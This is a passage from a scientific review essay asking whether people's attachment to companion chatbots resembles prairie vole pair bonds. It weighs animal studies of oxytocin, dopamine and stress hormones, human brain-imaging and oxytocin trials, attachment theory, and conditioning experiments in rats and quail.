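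Genetic work also suggests that preferring a partner and rejecting others are distinct modules of behaviour (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025, *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*). The Transmitter reports that voles without oxytocin receptors can form a partner preference but huddle with strangers more than normal voles do.

### The stress of losing a partner

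Oliver Bosch and his colleagues have done the most detailed work on what happens when a vole loses its mate. *On the nature of grief* (Dashti and Goncalves, 2026) reviews it alongside research on other species. Bosch's team separated males from either a female partner or a brother. Males that lost a partner had more of the stress hormone corticosterone and larger adrenal glands, which produce it. When put in water, they also spent more time floating and less time swimming, which researchers interpret as passive coping with stress. Losing a brother did not have these effects.

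The response depends on corticotropin-releasing factor, or CRF, a signalling molecule that helps start the body's reaction to stress. The CRF gene was more active in one part of the brain in males with a mate, whether or not they had been separated, so bonding may prepare the stress system to react to a loss. Blocking CRF receptors during the separation prevented the extra floating, a sign of distress, but the males still preferred their partner.

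Bosch's later experiments suggest that after a loss, CRF reduces the release of oxytocin in the accumbens. *Interactions between the κ opioid system, corticotropin-releasing hormone and oxytocin* describes two tests of this idea. In one, infusing oxytocin into the accumbens of separated males reduced their floating. In the other, reducing the number of oxytocin receptors there made males float more even while they lived with their partner. Most of this evidence comes from males. In pregnant females that had lost their mates, CRF gene activity rose in a different part of the brain from the one that changed in bonded males.

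Floating in a tank is a long way from human grief. Dashti and Goncalves call such behaviour "grief-like" because researchers have not established that other species understand death as permanent. Separated males also search for their partner, which looks more like longing. In work the review describes, they spent longer sniffing bedding that carried their partner's scent than did unpaired males, males still living with a partner or males separated from a male cagemate. A stranger's scent did not have this effect. About 30% of males that live with a female never develop a preference for her, and these males did not search more after separation, so living together was not enough to produce the response.

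*The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* argues that reward draws two animals together and that the distress of separation later helps to maintain the bond by driving them to reunite. This is plausible, but Bosch's male voles still preferred their partners after a drug removed one of the main signs of distress. Distress may still affect how hard a vole will work to get back to its partner, which a partner preference test would not measure.

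CRF also plays a role in forming bonds, not only in the response to losing them. Gossman and colleagues injected it into the ventral tegmental area, which supplies dopamine to the accumbens, before voles spent an hour with a potential mate. Both males and females later preferred that animal, while untreated voles had no preference. Blocking one type of CRF receptor in the same area prevented a preference from forming over 24 hours. A rise in CRF could therefore accompany the start of a bond as well as its end.

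### How a bond fades

Pierce and colleagues separated the 11 voles with dopamine sensors from their partners for four weeks, long enough for a vole to form a new bond, and then repeated the lever test. The voles pressed less often than before and took longer to enter either animal's chamber. They no longer released significantly more dopamine for the partner than for the stranger. Release had fallen at several points in the partner trials, including when the door opened, but had not changed in the stranger trials. If the sensors had deteriorated, the readings would probably have fallen in both kinds of trial.

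The voles still remembered their partners. They sniffed and huddled with them in more separate bouts than with strangers. Pierce and colleagues infer that the voles had come to value their partners less, and suggest that this might help a vole bond again.

The researchers also describe the experiment's limits. It had no control for the passage of time, such as voles that stayed with their partners for the same four weeks, and it doesn't show how quickly the change happens or whether it helps a vole adapt to loss. The sensor records the combined signal from many connections, so it can't show which ones received the dopamine. It also doesn't show whether oxytocin or opioids acted alongside the dopamine. The comparison of dopamine release during huddling after separation involved only five animals, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

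Other changes in the accumbens fade over a similar period. Sadino, Bradeen and colleagues (2023), in *Prolonged partner separation erodes nucleus accumbens transcriptional signatures of pair bonding*, studied the pattern of gene activity that accompanies bonding in males. According to Dashti and Goncalves's review, the pattern was largely intact after 48 hours apart and had almost vanished after four weeks, yet the males still preferred their partners. In another experiment in the review, males separated for four weeks became friendly towards strangers and stopped attacking intruders.

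Evidence on how long a vole's bond lasts is mixed, so four weeks should not be taken as its length. Wild males that lose a mate stay at a burrow for an average of 17 days before finding another, according to the same review. But Aragona and colleagues cite field studies in which voles rarely replaced a lost mate and a laboratory study in which most females never formed a second bond. Among other species, budgerigars have resumed a bond after 70 days apart. The vole research predicts that a bond can weaken during a long absence, but not how long this would take in people.

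### Friendship as an alternative comparison

Prairie voles also form lasting preferences for companions of the same sex, which Annaliese Beery's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, studies as a counterpart to human friendship. Much social use of chatbots involves no romance or sex, so these same-sex bonds may be a better comparison for it than mating bonds. They also seem to depend less on dopamine than mating bonds do.

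Lee and Beery (2021), in *The role of dopamine signaling in prairie vole peer relationships*, gave female voles the dopamine blocker haloperidol and housed each with an unfamiliar female for 24 hours. They tested four doses on groups of 12 to 17, including two doses that had prevented mate preferences in earlier work. Females preferred their new companion at every dose. But the untreated group's preference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether haloperidol weakened or strengthened the preference. It does show that females can form a preference for a companion while on the drug.

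The same researchers tested whether a companion's presence was rewarding. Over six days, females alternated between a cage shared with a companion and a cage where they were alone, each with its own type of bedding. Females with a new companion then spent more time than before on the bedding they associated with company. Haloperidol did not remove this effect, so company can apparently be rewarding without normal dopamine signalling. Females that had lived with the same companion since weaning showed no such change, although earlier work had found one in voles with mates. A preference for a long-term companion may therefore persist when her company is no longer measurably rewarding.

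Oxytocin seems to matter more for friends than for mates. Robert Sanders, writing for UC Berkeley, describes a 2025 study in which Alexis Black, Beery and their colleagues tested voles without oxytocin receptors. Normal voles came to prefer a new companion within about a day, but the mutants took up to a week. When the researchers put established companions in a larger group, normal voles stayed near their friend before mixing with others, while the mutants mixed immediately. Mutant females pressed a lever more for a mate than for a stranger, but no more for a friend than for a stranger. As in the studies of mates, the mutants may have compensated for the missing receptor during development.

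Friendships also seem easier to redirect. The Transmitter reported unpublished evidence from Thomas McHugh's laboratory in Japan that voles switch their preference from an existing friend to another companion if that companion presses a lever that brings food to both animals and the friend does not.

For most people who use chatbots socially, friendship looks like the better comparison. It doesn't require mating, and it leaves more room for other company. We can't tell which brain processes were involved when someone like Rae called her chatbot her husband, though the word may make her seem closer to a mated vole. The friendship comparison also has problems. Vole friends huddle and groom, which a chatbot cannot do. Lee and Beery tested only females, because unfamiliar adult males could not safely live together, and they kept each female alone for a week beforehand, which may have made company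 more rewarding than usual.

If friendship is the right comparison, the vole research gives much less support to the argument that engagement training strengthens a bond through dopamine. It still gives some, because a tie that can form without dopamine might grow stronger with more of it. Lee and Beery found that females given a dopamine-activating drug preferred a new companion after only six hours, but these females did not differ significantly from untreated ones. The researchers also warn that such drugs can reinforce behaviour that would not occur naturally. In one experiment they cite, male rats given a D2 activator came to prefer familiar males to receptive females. A heavily optimised chatbot might act more like such a drug than like a friend, but the vole studies provide no evidence either way.

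### Signs that a pair-bond account predicts

A preference for one companion would not be enough to identify a pair bond, since vole friends show it too. If a person's tie to a chatbot resembled a vole's pair bond, researchers should find most of the following signs together:

- Selectivity: the person chooses one particular chatbot over an unfamiliar one that is equally capable.
- Effortful seeking: the person will wait, pay or overcome an obstacle to reach that chatbot when an easier alternative is available. Frequent use of an app that is always open is much weaker evidence.
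- Rejection of alternatives: the person avoids or dislikes possible replacements, rather than merely using them less.
- Distress at loss: losing the chatbot causes more distress than losing another service that the person used just as much.
- Fading after long absence: the chatbot's pull weakens over time apart, even though the person still remembers and recognises it.

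## Whether human attachment works the same way

The second step of the argument is that human attachment uses the same process as vole bonding. The evidence is indirect. Researchers can block a receptor in a vole's accumbens while it gets to know a partner and see whether it still comes to prefer that partner, but they can't do this experiment on people. Instead, they scan people who are already in love, or give them oxytocin as a nasal spray and look for changes in how they respond to their partner. The results suggest that reward regions take part in human love, but they don't show that human bonds form there the way vole bonds do.

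Shared ancestry is some reason to expect humans and prairie voles to form bonds in the same way. *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* suggests that bonds between mates probably evolved from the older system that draws mammal mothers to their young, which also uses oxytocin and dopamine. Early care seems to affect adult bonding in both species. Prairie voles raised by their mother alone are slower to prefer a partner than those raised by both parents, and people who had secure attachments as children tend to report happier relationships, though many other things could explain the human link. But montane voles inherited the same chemicals and don't pair up, so shared ancestry isn't enough to show that human bonding works the same way.

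### Scanning people in love

Most human studies use functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. It can't detect dopamine or distinguish D1 receptors from D2 receptors. *An attachment theoretical perspective for the neural representation of close others* describes the earliest study, by Andreas Bartels and Semir Zeki, in which people who were deeply in love looked at photographs of their partner and of three friends. The partner's face produced more activity than the friends' faces did in several regions, including the caudate nucleus and putamen, which are rich in dopamine.

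Results for the nucleus accumbens have been less consistent. *Reduced neural specificity for a romantic partner in the nucleus accumbens* (Fujisaki, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier studies that compared partners with friends of the opposite sex. Two found more accumbens activity for the partner, two found no difference and one found less.

Fujisaki's team tried a more sensitive method on 47 heterosexual men in their twenties, who had been with their partners for 18 months on average. In each trial, a man in the scanner saw the face of his partner, a female friend or a male friend. About two seconds later a white square flashed, and if he pressed a button in time, he saw a short clip of that person smiling at him. The researchers analysed the seconds when he was anticipating the smile. The task resembles the one in which voles press a lever to reach a partner or a stranger.

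The men pressed slightly faster for their partner than for either friend. Overall accumbens activity did not differ significantly between the partner and the female friend, so the researchers trained a computer program to look for differences in the pattern of activity across the region. The program scored 0.57 at distinguishing the partner from the female friend, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could not reliably distinguish the partner from the male friend.

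This is some evidence that the human accumbens responds specifically to a partner, but the signal is weak. The caudate and putamen also distinguished the partner from the female friend, and distinguished her from the male friend, whereas in voles these regions don't seem to contribute to bonding. Fujisaki and colleagues put more weight on a second analysis, in which the response to the female friend was closer to the response to the male friend than to the partner only in the accumbens. They did not directly test whether the accumbens differed from the other regions in this respect.

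Frequency of contact may explain part of the result. The men had messaged or phoned their partner on 28 of the previous 30 days, the male friend on about 10 and the female friend on about 4. The more a man's contact with his partner exceeded his contact with his male friend, the better the program could tell the two apart. Activity in the accumbens may therefore reflect how close or familiar someone is rather than whether that person is a mate.

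The men in longer relationships had less distinct responses to their partner. Fujisaki and colleagues suggest that passion gives way to something more like friendship, and that other processes then maintain the bond, as they do in voles. Their study compared different men at one point in time, so it can't show that any man's response faded. *Romantic love evolved by co-opting mother-infant bonding* cites a finding that is harder to reconcile with a simple reward account. Among people in love, those with less activity in the right accumbens were more likely to be with the same partner 40 months later.

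### Trials of oxytocin

Oxytocin trials come closer to the vole experiments because researchers administer the hormone. Scheele, Wille and colleagues (2013), in *Oxytocin enhances brain reward system responses in men*, ran the same experiment on two groups of 20 men in relationships. Each man was scanned once after an oxytocin spray and once after a placebo, and neither he nor the experimenters knew which he had received. He looked at photographs of his partner and of an unfamiliar woman whom independent judges had rated about equally attractive. The second group also saw a woman they knew well.

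After oxytocin, the men rated their partner as more attractive relative to the unfamiliar woman. The change was small, at 0.27 standard deviations in the first group and 0.17 in the second, where the overall test for the effect fell just short of significance. Oxytocin also increased the response to the partner in the accumbens and the ventral tegmental area. In the left accumbens, the response also increased relative to the familiar woman, which suggests that familiarity alone does not explain it.

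On placebo, the men's reward regions responded no more to their partner's face than to the stranger's. Scheele and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a difference because they asked people to think about their partner while looking at the picture. If so, the reward response depends partly on what a person is remembering or imagining, and seeing a face may not be enough to produce it.

The results in women are weaker. *Hormonal contraceptives suppress oxytocin-induced brain reward responses to the partner's face*, by Scheele, Plota and colleagues, reports a study of 40 women that found no partner-specific effect of oxytocin on the brain in the group as a whole. The researchers found one in the accumbens only when they separately analysed the women who were not using hormonal contraception. In the attractiveness ratings, the difference between users and non-users was not significant.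 Contraceptive hormones could plausibly interfere with oxytocin, but analyses of subgroups this small often produce false positives.

Some striking findings about oxytocin in people have failed to replicate, which is a wider reason for caution. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that an oxytocin spray made people more trusting, in what became the most cited paper on the hormone. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) report in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* that six studies had failed to replicate the result by 2015. They add that the original study's senior researcher then helped run a large preregistered replication, and that in 2020 the team said it could no longer endorse the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) twice failed to reproduce another result, in which people given oxytocin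 had been more willing to leave an envelope of private information unsealed. Their data rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Other oxytocin research has had no more success. In a trial of 250 children and adolescents with autism, 24 weeks of daily oxytocin did not improve any outcome. Some researchers have linked a common variant of the oxytocin receptor gene to empathy and happier marriages, but an analysis of more than 8,000 people found no connection between the variant and empathy. Oxytocin is also difficult to measure in blood. Leng and colleagues found that half of the 20 most cited papers on oxytocin levels had skipped a step that removes interfering proteins. Those papers reported levels tens or hundreds of times higher than papers that had included it. A blood test showing raised oxytocin in new lovers or chatbot users would mean little without that step.

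It is also unclear how the spray affects the brain. In rats, a large dose greatly increased oxytocin in the blood but did not significantly increase it in the fluid around the brain. Some changes seen in brain scans could therefore result from the hormone's effects elsewhere in the body. This does not seem to explain all of them, because one study found that a spray and an injection into a vein affected blood flow differently in parts of the human brain.

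The vole account requires oxytocin receptors in the accumbens, and people may not have many there. Baribeau and Anagnostou (2015), in *Oxytocin and vasopressin*, do not list the accumbens among the places where researchers have detected the receptor in human brain tissue, though they caution that the receptor is hard to map in people. In primates it seems to be concentrated in regions that handle sight and attention, so oxytocin might make a partner's face more noticeable without acting directly on the accumbens.

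None of the failed replications retested the partner studies, though Scheele's team did repeat its own experiment. Still, two groups of 20 men tested by one laboratory are weak evidence of how people bond. The trials also couldn't test how bonds form, since every participant already had a partner.

### Why activity in a reward region does not identify a bond

In 2011 the New York Times published "You Love Your iPhone, Literally", an opinion piece by the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom. He had scanned people's brains while they saw or heard their phones and found activity in the insula, which he linked to love and compassion. Poldrack (2011) objected on behalf of a group of neuroscientists in *NYT Letter to the Editor*, pointing out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in research on decisions it is more often associated with negative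 emotions than with positive ones.

Lindstrom's mistake is an example of reverse inference, which means reasoning backwards from activity in a brain region to a particular mental state. How far such reasoning can be trusted depends on how selective the region is. In terms of odds:

odds of a bond after the scan = odds before the scan × P(activity if there is a bond) / P(activity if there is not)

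A response in the accumbens is weaker evidence of a bond if the region often responds to other things too. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that it responds in 80% of people who see something they are bonded to and in 60% of people who see something they merely enjoy. If a chatbot user had a 30% chance of being bonded before the scan, a response would raise that chance to only 36%. If the region responded in only 5% of people without a bond, the same response would raise it to 87%.

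Many things besides attachment activate the nucleus accumbens. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* lists food, money, social approval, jokes and surprising outcomes among the things that activate the ventral striatum, the area that contains it. *Neural mechanisms of brand love relationship dynamics* reports that love of a brand and love of a person both begin with reward learning, but that only love of a person involved regions associated with caring about others. Accumbens activity in a chatbot user's scan therefore could not distinguish a bond from enjoyment of a pleasant conversation or a funny reply.

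Better designs can reduce the problem. Fujisaki's team asked whether the accumbens responds differently to a partner than to a friend, which is closer to what a bond means than whether it responds at all. *Neuroimaging of human and non-human animal emotion and affect* makes the more basic point that nobody can observe a pair bond directly in any species. Researchers infer it from signs of emotion and behaviour such as staying close, and a scan can add to that evidence but not replace it.

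### The objection from infant attachment

The idea that love grows out of reward is older than the vole research, and attachment theory began partly as a rejection of that idea. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychoanalysts and learning theorists held that an infant loves its mother because she feeds it. The learning theorists considered her a conditioned reward whose face and voice became attractive by repeatedly coinciding with milk. The leading account of vole bonding is very similar, with mating in place of milk.

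In 1958, John Bowlby argued against what he called the "cupboard love" theory, that infants become attached to caregivers because caregivers feed them. In his view, infants have an inborn tendency to stay near a caregiver, because infants that wandered off were more likely to die. Crying, clinging and following keep the caregiver close, he argued, and infants don't have to learn them through feeding. He drew on work by the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, whose newly hatched goslings followed the first moving thing they saw even though it had never fed them.

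The American psychologist Harry Harlow published the best-known test in the same year. He took infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers soon after birth and gave each two artificial mothers, a bare wire frame and a frame covered in soft cloth. The wire mother held the milk bottle for half of the monkeys, and the cloth mother held it for the other half. Both groups spent most of their time on the cloth mother. Monkeys that fed from the wire mother went to it to drink and then returned to the cloth one.

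The monkeys also behaved as attachment theory would predict. When Harlow frightened them with a mechanical toy, they ran to the cloth mother, clung to it and then turned to look at the toy. In a strange room, they explored if the cloth mother was there and often froze or crouched if it was not. The cloth mother served as both a safe haven and a secure base, even for monkeys it had never fed.

Observations of infants suggest that human attachment works similarly. Rudolph Schaffer and Peggy Emerson followed 60 infants in Glasgow in the early 1960s and found that many were most attached to someone other than the person who usually fed and washed them. The infants tended to become attached to people who responded quickly to their signals and played with them.

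Experiments on rats suggest that attachment can survive punishment. Regina Sullivan and her colleagues paired an unfamiliar smell, such as peppermint, with a mild electric shock. Pups older than about ten days learned to avoid the smell, as an adult would. Younger pups learned to approach it, even though they reacted to the shock as painful. A newborn rat can't survive without its mother, so it would die if it learned to avoid her smell because she sometimes stepped on it. The difference depends on stress hormones, which are low in very young pups. When the researchers raised those hormones, young pups learned to avoid the smell too. Children also become attached to parents who mistreat them, but nobody can test whether the same process is responsible.

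### Contact as a reward

Someone who favours the reward account can reply that Harlow refuted only the idea that food is the reward. Soft contact may be rewarding in itself, and so may relief from fear. On this view, the cloth mother became attractive because the monkeys felt better when they clung to it.

Researchers can test whether contact is rewarding separately from whether animals become attached to whoever provides it, so this reply is not circular. Rodents come to prefer a place where they have experienced social touch, and such touch releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. People can be comforted without contact. *Viewing Pictures of a Romantic Partner Reduces Experimental Pain* describes people who looked at a photograph of their partner while a device heated their skin. The photograph reduced their pain, and it engaged reward regions more than a picture of an acquaintance or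 a distracting task did.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that reward has nothing to do with attachment. It is also relevant to chatbots, which can't feed anyone but can offer comfort. However, it leaves two parts of the objection unanswered.

One difficulty for a reward account is that attachment figures serve as a secure base for exploration. Harlow's monkeys left the cloth mother to explore, and did so more readily when it was there. If it were simply a strong reward, they should have stayed as close to it as possible. A reward theorist can say that contact is worth more to a frightened monkey, just as food is worth more to a hungry one. That explains why the monkey returns, and perhaps why it leaves once it is calm, but it relies as much on fear and safety, the starting point of Bowlby's theory, as on reward. *An attachment theoretical perspective* offers a sensible compromise,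 in which early reward leads new lovers to seek each other out and attachment itself develops later.

The rat pups learned by pairing, which supports the idea that a caregiver's cues acquire value through association. But a painful event strengthened the attraction, so how pleasant an experience is doesn't always predict whether it will build attachment. Something similar may occur in adult voles, which formed a preference after Gossman and colleagues injected the stress signal CRF into the ventral tegmental area. A user's enjoyment of a companion chatbot is therefore a poor measure of attachment, and a guilt-inducing plea might not drive the user away. Even rats lose this tendency within days, however, so the findings don't justify assuming that adults bond with whatever hurts them.

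### Where people differ from voles

Several human traits make it easier to become attached to a chatbot, but most of them also make the attachment less like a vole's pair bond.

People can bond without mating or even touching. Voles can bond without mating too, but normally only after many hours of huddling or other company. Some couples wait until marriage to have sex and are bonded well before that, and people fall in love through letters. People also rely on sight for much of what voles do by smell, and a chatbot can have a face. The lack of a body is therefore not decisive, which makes a vole-like bond with a chatbot more likely. Even in voles, stimulating the right pathway with light made females prefer a male they could not touch. But bodies still seem to matter. *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding* mentions a study of real dates in which attraction was associated with synchrony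 between the two people's heart rates, which is impossible with a chatbot, and not with how much they laughed or made eye contact.

A person can also have several attachments at once. *Six types of loves differentially recruit reward and social cognition brain areas* (Rinne, Lahnakoski and colleagues, 2024) reports brain scans of 55 Finnish parents in relationships, taken while they listened to recordings of an actor describing short scenes, such as a child running towards them across a meadow. The researchers left touch out of every scene. Compared with a neutral story, scenes about a partner, a child and a friend all increased activity in reward regions, while scenes about strangers, pets and nature had weaker effects. Each scene ended by telling the listener that they felt love, so some of the activity may reflect an effort to follow instructions. Still, few would dispute that people can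 love a partner, children and friends at the same time. People can also become attached to a chatbot without giving up any of these relationships, so the attachment is less likely to resemble a mating bond, which involves hostility to strangers, and perhaps more likely to resemble a friendship between voles.

People also form attachments to figures they can't meet. Many bereaved people still talk to a dead husband or wife and feel comforted. The psychologist Lee Kirkpatrick has argued that believers use God as a safe haven and a secure base. Readers grieve for characters in novels. Reward regions may be involved in some of these attachments. Mary-Frances O'Connor and colleagues (2008) scanned 23 women who had lost a mother or sister. In those with prolonged, severe grief, reminders of the dead relative activated the accumbens, and the activation was stronger the more they yearned for her.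 But these women had known the person they missed. Nobody meets God or a fictional character the way one vole meets another, so imagination and stories must be enough to start an attachment. If users become attached to chatbots that way, the bond is less likely to resemble a vole's. However, a chatbot answers, so it can supply the repeated rewards that a character in a novel can't.

Language lets people bond over what the other says and what they believe the other thinks. In the Finnish study, love for people activated brain regions used for thinking about other minds more than love for pets or nature did. Those regions also responded more to stories about pets in pet owners, so experience with a particular companion may affect how far we treat it as having a mind. A change in belief can also end an attachment quickly. A person who learns of an affair may see years of kindness differently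 overnight. The same should apply to a user who decides that a chatbot's affection is fake, or who stops trusting its advice, as Ayrin did. Nothing suggests that a vole can revise its bond this way. A chatbot bond is less like a vole's because the same words could be rewarding or repellent depending on what the user believes about them.

Finally, culture affects whom people may love and what they call it. Human marriage customs range from lifelong monogamy to having several wives, while prairie voles have no learned rules of this kind. Culture also supplies roles such as husband, so one user may call a chatbot a husband and hold a wedding, while another with the same feelings calls it an app and is embarrassed. Human attachment is therefore less likely to resemble a vole's bond, since expectations partly replace the repeated reward that helps form the bond in voles. Any resemblance is also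 harder to detect, because two people who use the same word for a chatbot may have different ties to it.

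## What a chatbot can supply to the bonding process

In the third step of the argument, a chatbot supplies reward tied to one recognisable partner. Because a chatbot can't mate or huddle, most of that reward would have to come from what it says. No known study has measured activity in the brain's reward system while people used their own companion chatbot. The closest evidence comes from studies of rats trained with scents, girls who texted their mothers and people with robot pets.

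### Which inputs are missing

| Input | Text chatbot | Voice chatbot | Companion robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | No | No | Yes, in some cases with warmth |
| Scent | No | No | Not that of a living partner |
| Sex | Words that accompany the user's own arousal | The same, spoken | Not from the pet-like robots studied so far |
| Voice | No | Yes | Speech or animal-like sounds |
| Responsiveness | To what the user writes | To what the user says | To touch and movement, and in some cases speech |
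| Stable identity | Name, style and memory | Also a recognisable voice | Also a single body |

Touch is the main thing a chatbot can't supply. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) sets two requirements for a social bond. The person must prefer one particular partner, and that partner must measurably affect the person's body, such as by lowering stress hormones or dulling pain. Some of these effects need physical contact. For example, skin-to-skin contact steadies a newborn's heart rate and temperature, and Khan and Blagrove don't think testing for an equivalent is feasible even with today's robots. Other effects may not need contact. A photograph of a partner can reduce pain, so a message from a chatbot might too.

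A chatbot's lack of a scent matters less, because people can recognise it by many other features. However, an update can change its manner overnight, which doesn't happen to a vole's smell.

Khan and Blagrove warn that the preference for one partner is easy to fake. A chatbot that remembers a user's history and calls her by name will seem like a particular individual, regardless of what is happening in her body. "Fake" is perhaps too strong, since a user who prefers a chatbot because it remembers her still prefers it. But memory complicates any comparison with voles. A user might choose her companion over an equally capable but unfamiliar chatbot only to avoid explaining her family again. A fair version of the partner preference test would give both chatbots the same memories of her.

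A chatbot is best at supplying responsiveness. The infants in Glasgow tended to become attached to people who answered their signals quickly, and no human partner can reply as fast or as often as software does.

### How a scent can decide which partner a rat prefers

Rats don't normally form pairs, so they are useful for testing how far learning alone can produce a preference. Kippin et al. (1998), in *Olfactory conditioning of sexual behavior in the male rat (Rattus norvegicus)*, gave males access to females that either smelled of almond or had no added scent. The scented females were sexually receptive for one group of males and unreceptive for another, while for a third group the scent was unrelated to receptivity. The males then chose between two receptive females, only one of them scented. The first group preferred to ejaculate with the scented female, the second preferred the unscented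 one and the third had no preference. The males' preferences therefore came from what they had learned the scent predicted rather than from any attraction to almond itself.

*The role of orgasm in the development and shaping of partner preferences* (Coria-Avila, Herrera-Covarrubias and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which males mated with an unscented female, and researchers swapped her for a scented one during the rest period after ejaculation. The males later preferred scented females, so presenting the cue just after the reward was enough to create the preference.

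Many kinds of cue can become the basis of a learned mate preference. *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* (Quintana, Mac Cionnaith and Pfaus, 2022) reports that male rats have learned to prefer females wearing a small jacket, and even females that smelled of cadaverine, an odour rats normally avoid. The reward doesn't have to be sexual. Researchers gently stroked male pups in the presence of a lemon scent, and as adults these males preferred a lemon-scented female in their first sexual experience.

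This tests conditioned reward more directly than the vole studies do. However, the rats learned to prefer a type of partner. Females trained with almond scent later preferred unfamiliar males that smelled of almond. If a person bonded with a chatbot in this way, a good copy should satisfy them. Chen rebuilt her lost companion on another platform and was not satisfied, though her copy may have been a poor one.

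Experience can also make rats more selective about individuals. Coria-Avila and colleagues describe females whose first matings were all with the same male and who could control the pace. When another receptive female was present, they stayed close to the male, blocked the other female's way and mounted her if she approached him. Females that had mated with a different male each time did not do this. So repeated reward from one individual can produce something like mate guarding, even in a species that doesn't pair up. For a chatbot, this would make a stable identity more important than any single feature.

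The chemistry only partly matches the vole account. An opioid blocker stopped male rats from learning the scent preference, but a dopamine blocker did not. In females, either drug stopped it. Opioid blockers also prevent pair bonds in voles, so the focus on dopamine may leave out part of what makes a partner rewarding. The location differs too. *Estrous odors and sexually conditioned neutral odors activate separate neural pathways* (Kippin, Cain and Pfaus, 2003) found that the learned almond scent activated the core of the accumbens, whereas D2 drugs affected bonding in voles only in the shell. Coria-Avila and colleagues suggest that preferences based on sexual reward are short-lived in rats but can be long-lasting in voles.

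### Whether a cue can replace a partner

Both partners in these choice tests were live rats. The scent decided which one a rat preferred, but no test offered scent alone against a live animal. The scent also doesn't seem to have been what made females attractive. *The nature of the conditioned response mediating olfactory conditioned ejaculatory preference* (Kippin and Pfaus, 2001) found no sign that trained males took longer to ejaculate when the only available female was unscented, but the scent did lead them to direct sexual behaviour at unreceptive females.

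In experiments on Japanese quail, researchers repeatedly showed males a terrycloth object before letting them mate with a live female. *Sexual Fetishism in a Quail (Coturnix japonica) Model System* reports that about half of the males began to copulate with the object. When these males later met a female with the object present, they still mated with her, but more slowly and less efficiently than other males. *An animal model of fetishism* (2004) found that only the males that copulated with the object kept responding to it without further access to females. For at least some birds, then, a cue can become a sexual target itself, although it did not replace the live female.

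### Erotic role-play with a chatbot

In erotic role-play, the chatbot provides the words, but most of the reward comes from the user's own body. Both reviews describe the closest animal experiment, which was done on female rats. Researchers stimulated each female's clitoris by hand at intervals near an almond-scented gauze pad, with no male present. The females later solicited almond-scented males more than unscented ones, but did not favour them for ejaculation. Sexual reward can therefore make a cue attractive even without a partner present, and a companion's name, voice or writing style could plausibly become attractive to a user in the same way.

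The prediction is less certain because of a variation in which the scent was on a male that the female could perceive through a screen but not reach. She did not learn to prefer him. The researchers suggested that being unable to reach him inhibited her sexually. A chatbot could resemble either the gauze pad or the male behind the screen, depending on whether its lack of a body frustrates the user.

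Two other findings suggest when role-play might affect attachment most. If people learn as male rats do, affectionate conversation right after orgasm should affect attachment more than the role-play before it, and a user who closes the app immediately should learn less. Earlier experience may also limit the effect. In an experiment that Quintana and colleagues review, males that had ejaculated just once with an unscented female did not develop a preference for almond scent, even after ten later matings with almond-scented females. By analogy, role-play would have less influence on an adult with a long sexual history than on someone with none. Nobody has tested either prediction in people.

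The rat studies also provide no evidence about love. A rat that ejaculates with the almond-scented female would not necessarily miss her, work to get back to her or turn to her when frightened. Someone could find a chatbot's style arousing for the same reason without being attached to it, and many people are attached to chatbots they have never had sexual conversations with.

### Speech and text after a stressful task

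The best human evidence on what text leaves out comes from an experiment on girls and their mothers, reported in *Instant messages vs. speech* (Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues, 2011). The researchers asked 68 girls aged 7 to 12 to give a speech and do arithmetic in front of an audience trained not to react. They then randomly assigned the girls to four groups of 17. For the next 15 minutes, one group was with their mothers, one spoke to them by phone, one exchanged instant messages with them and one had no contact. The researchers measured oxytocin in the girls' urine and cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva.

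| Contact with mother | Oxytocin | Cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Higher | Lower |
| By phone | Higher | Lower |
| By instant message | Same as no contact | Same as no contact |
| None | Lower | Higher |

The differences were large. The test statistics imply that the type of contact accounted for about 30% of the variation in oxytocin change and 25% in cortisol change. They also imply that the analysis covered only about 55 of the girls.

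Seltzer and colleagues conclude that the comfort came from the sound of a familiar voice, not the words. If that is right, a text chatbot lacks an important source of comfort that a voice chatbot might supply. But no group heard a stranger or a synthetic voice, so the experiment doesn't show whether any warm voice would comfort a child or only one the child already loves.

The messages may also have worked unusually badly in this study. Many mothers typed slowly, often far more slowly than their daughters. Most messages were bland, asking how the task went or what to have for dinner, perhaps because the mothers knew the researchers might read them. Girls of that age may not have been used to texting a parent for comfort. A chatbot replies fluently and immediately, and its users have chosen to confide in it by text, so the result is weaker evidence against chatbots than it first appears.

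The experiment also tested comfort within an existing bond, not the formation of a new one. Touch added no measurable effect to voice in this experiment, but *Maternal Voice and Tactile Stimulation Modulate Oxytocin in Mothers* reports that oxytocin rose notably in mothers of premature babies when the mothers combined speech with touch.

### Hormones and companion robots

Robots provide the touch that chatbots lack, so they should be more likely to affect oxytocin. Imamura, Gozu and colleagues (2023), in *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships*, studied the LOVOT, a warm, wheeled robot that weighs about four kilograms, follows people with its eyes and prompts them to hug it. They compared 24 women who had lived with one for more than two months with 23 who had never had one. The owners had more than twice as much oxytocin in their morning urine.

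The difference is about three standard deviations, large enough to call for caution. The researchers did not measure the owners' oxytocin before they bought the robot, so women with high levels may be more likely to want one. Owners also reported more anxiety than non-owners when they arrived at the laboratory, and stress can raise oxytocin. Fifteen minutes with the robot did not significantly raise oxytocin in either group, but cortisol fell by 38% in owners and 17% in non-owners. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the robot's manufacturer.

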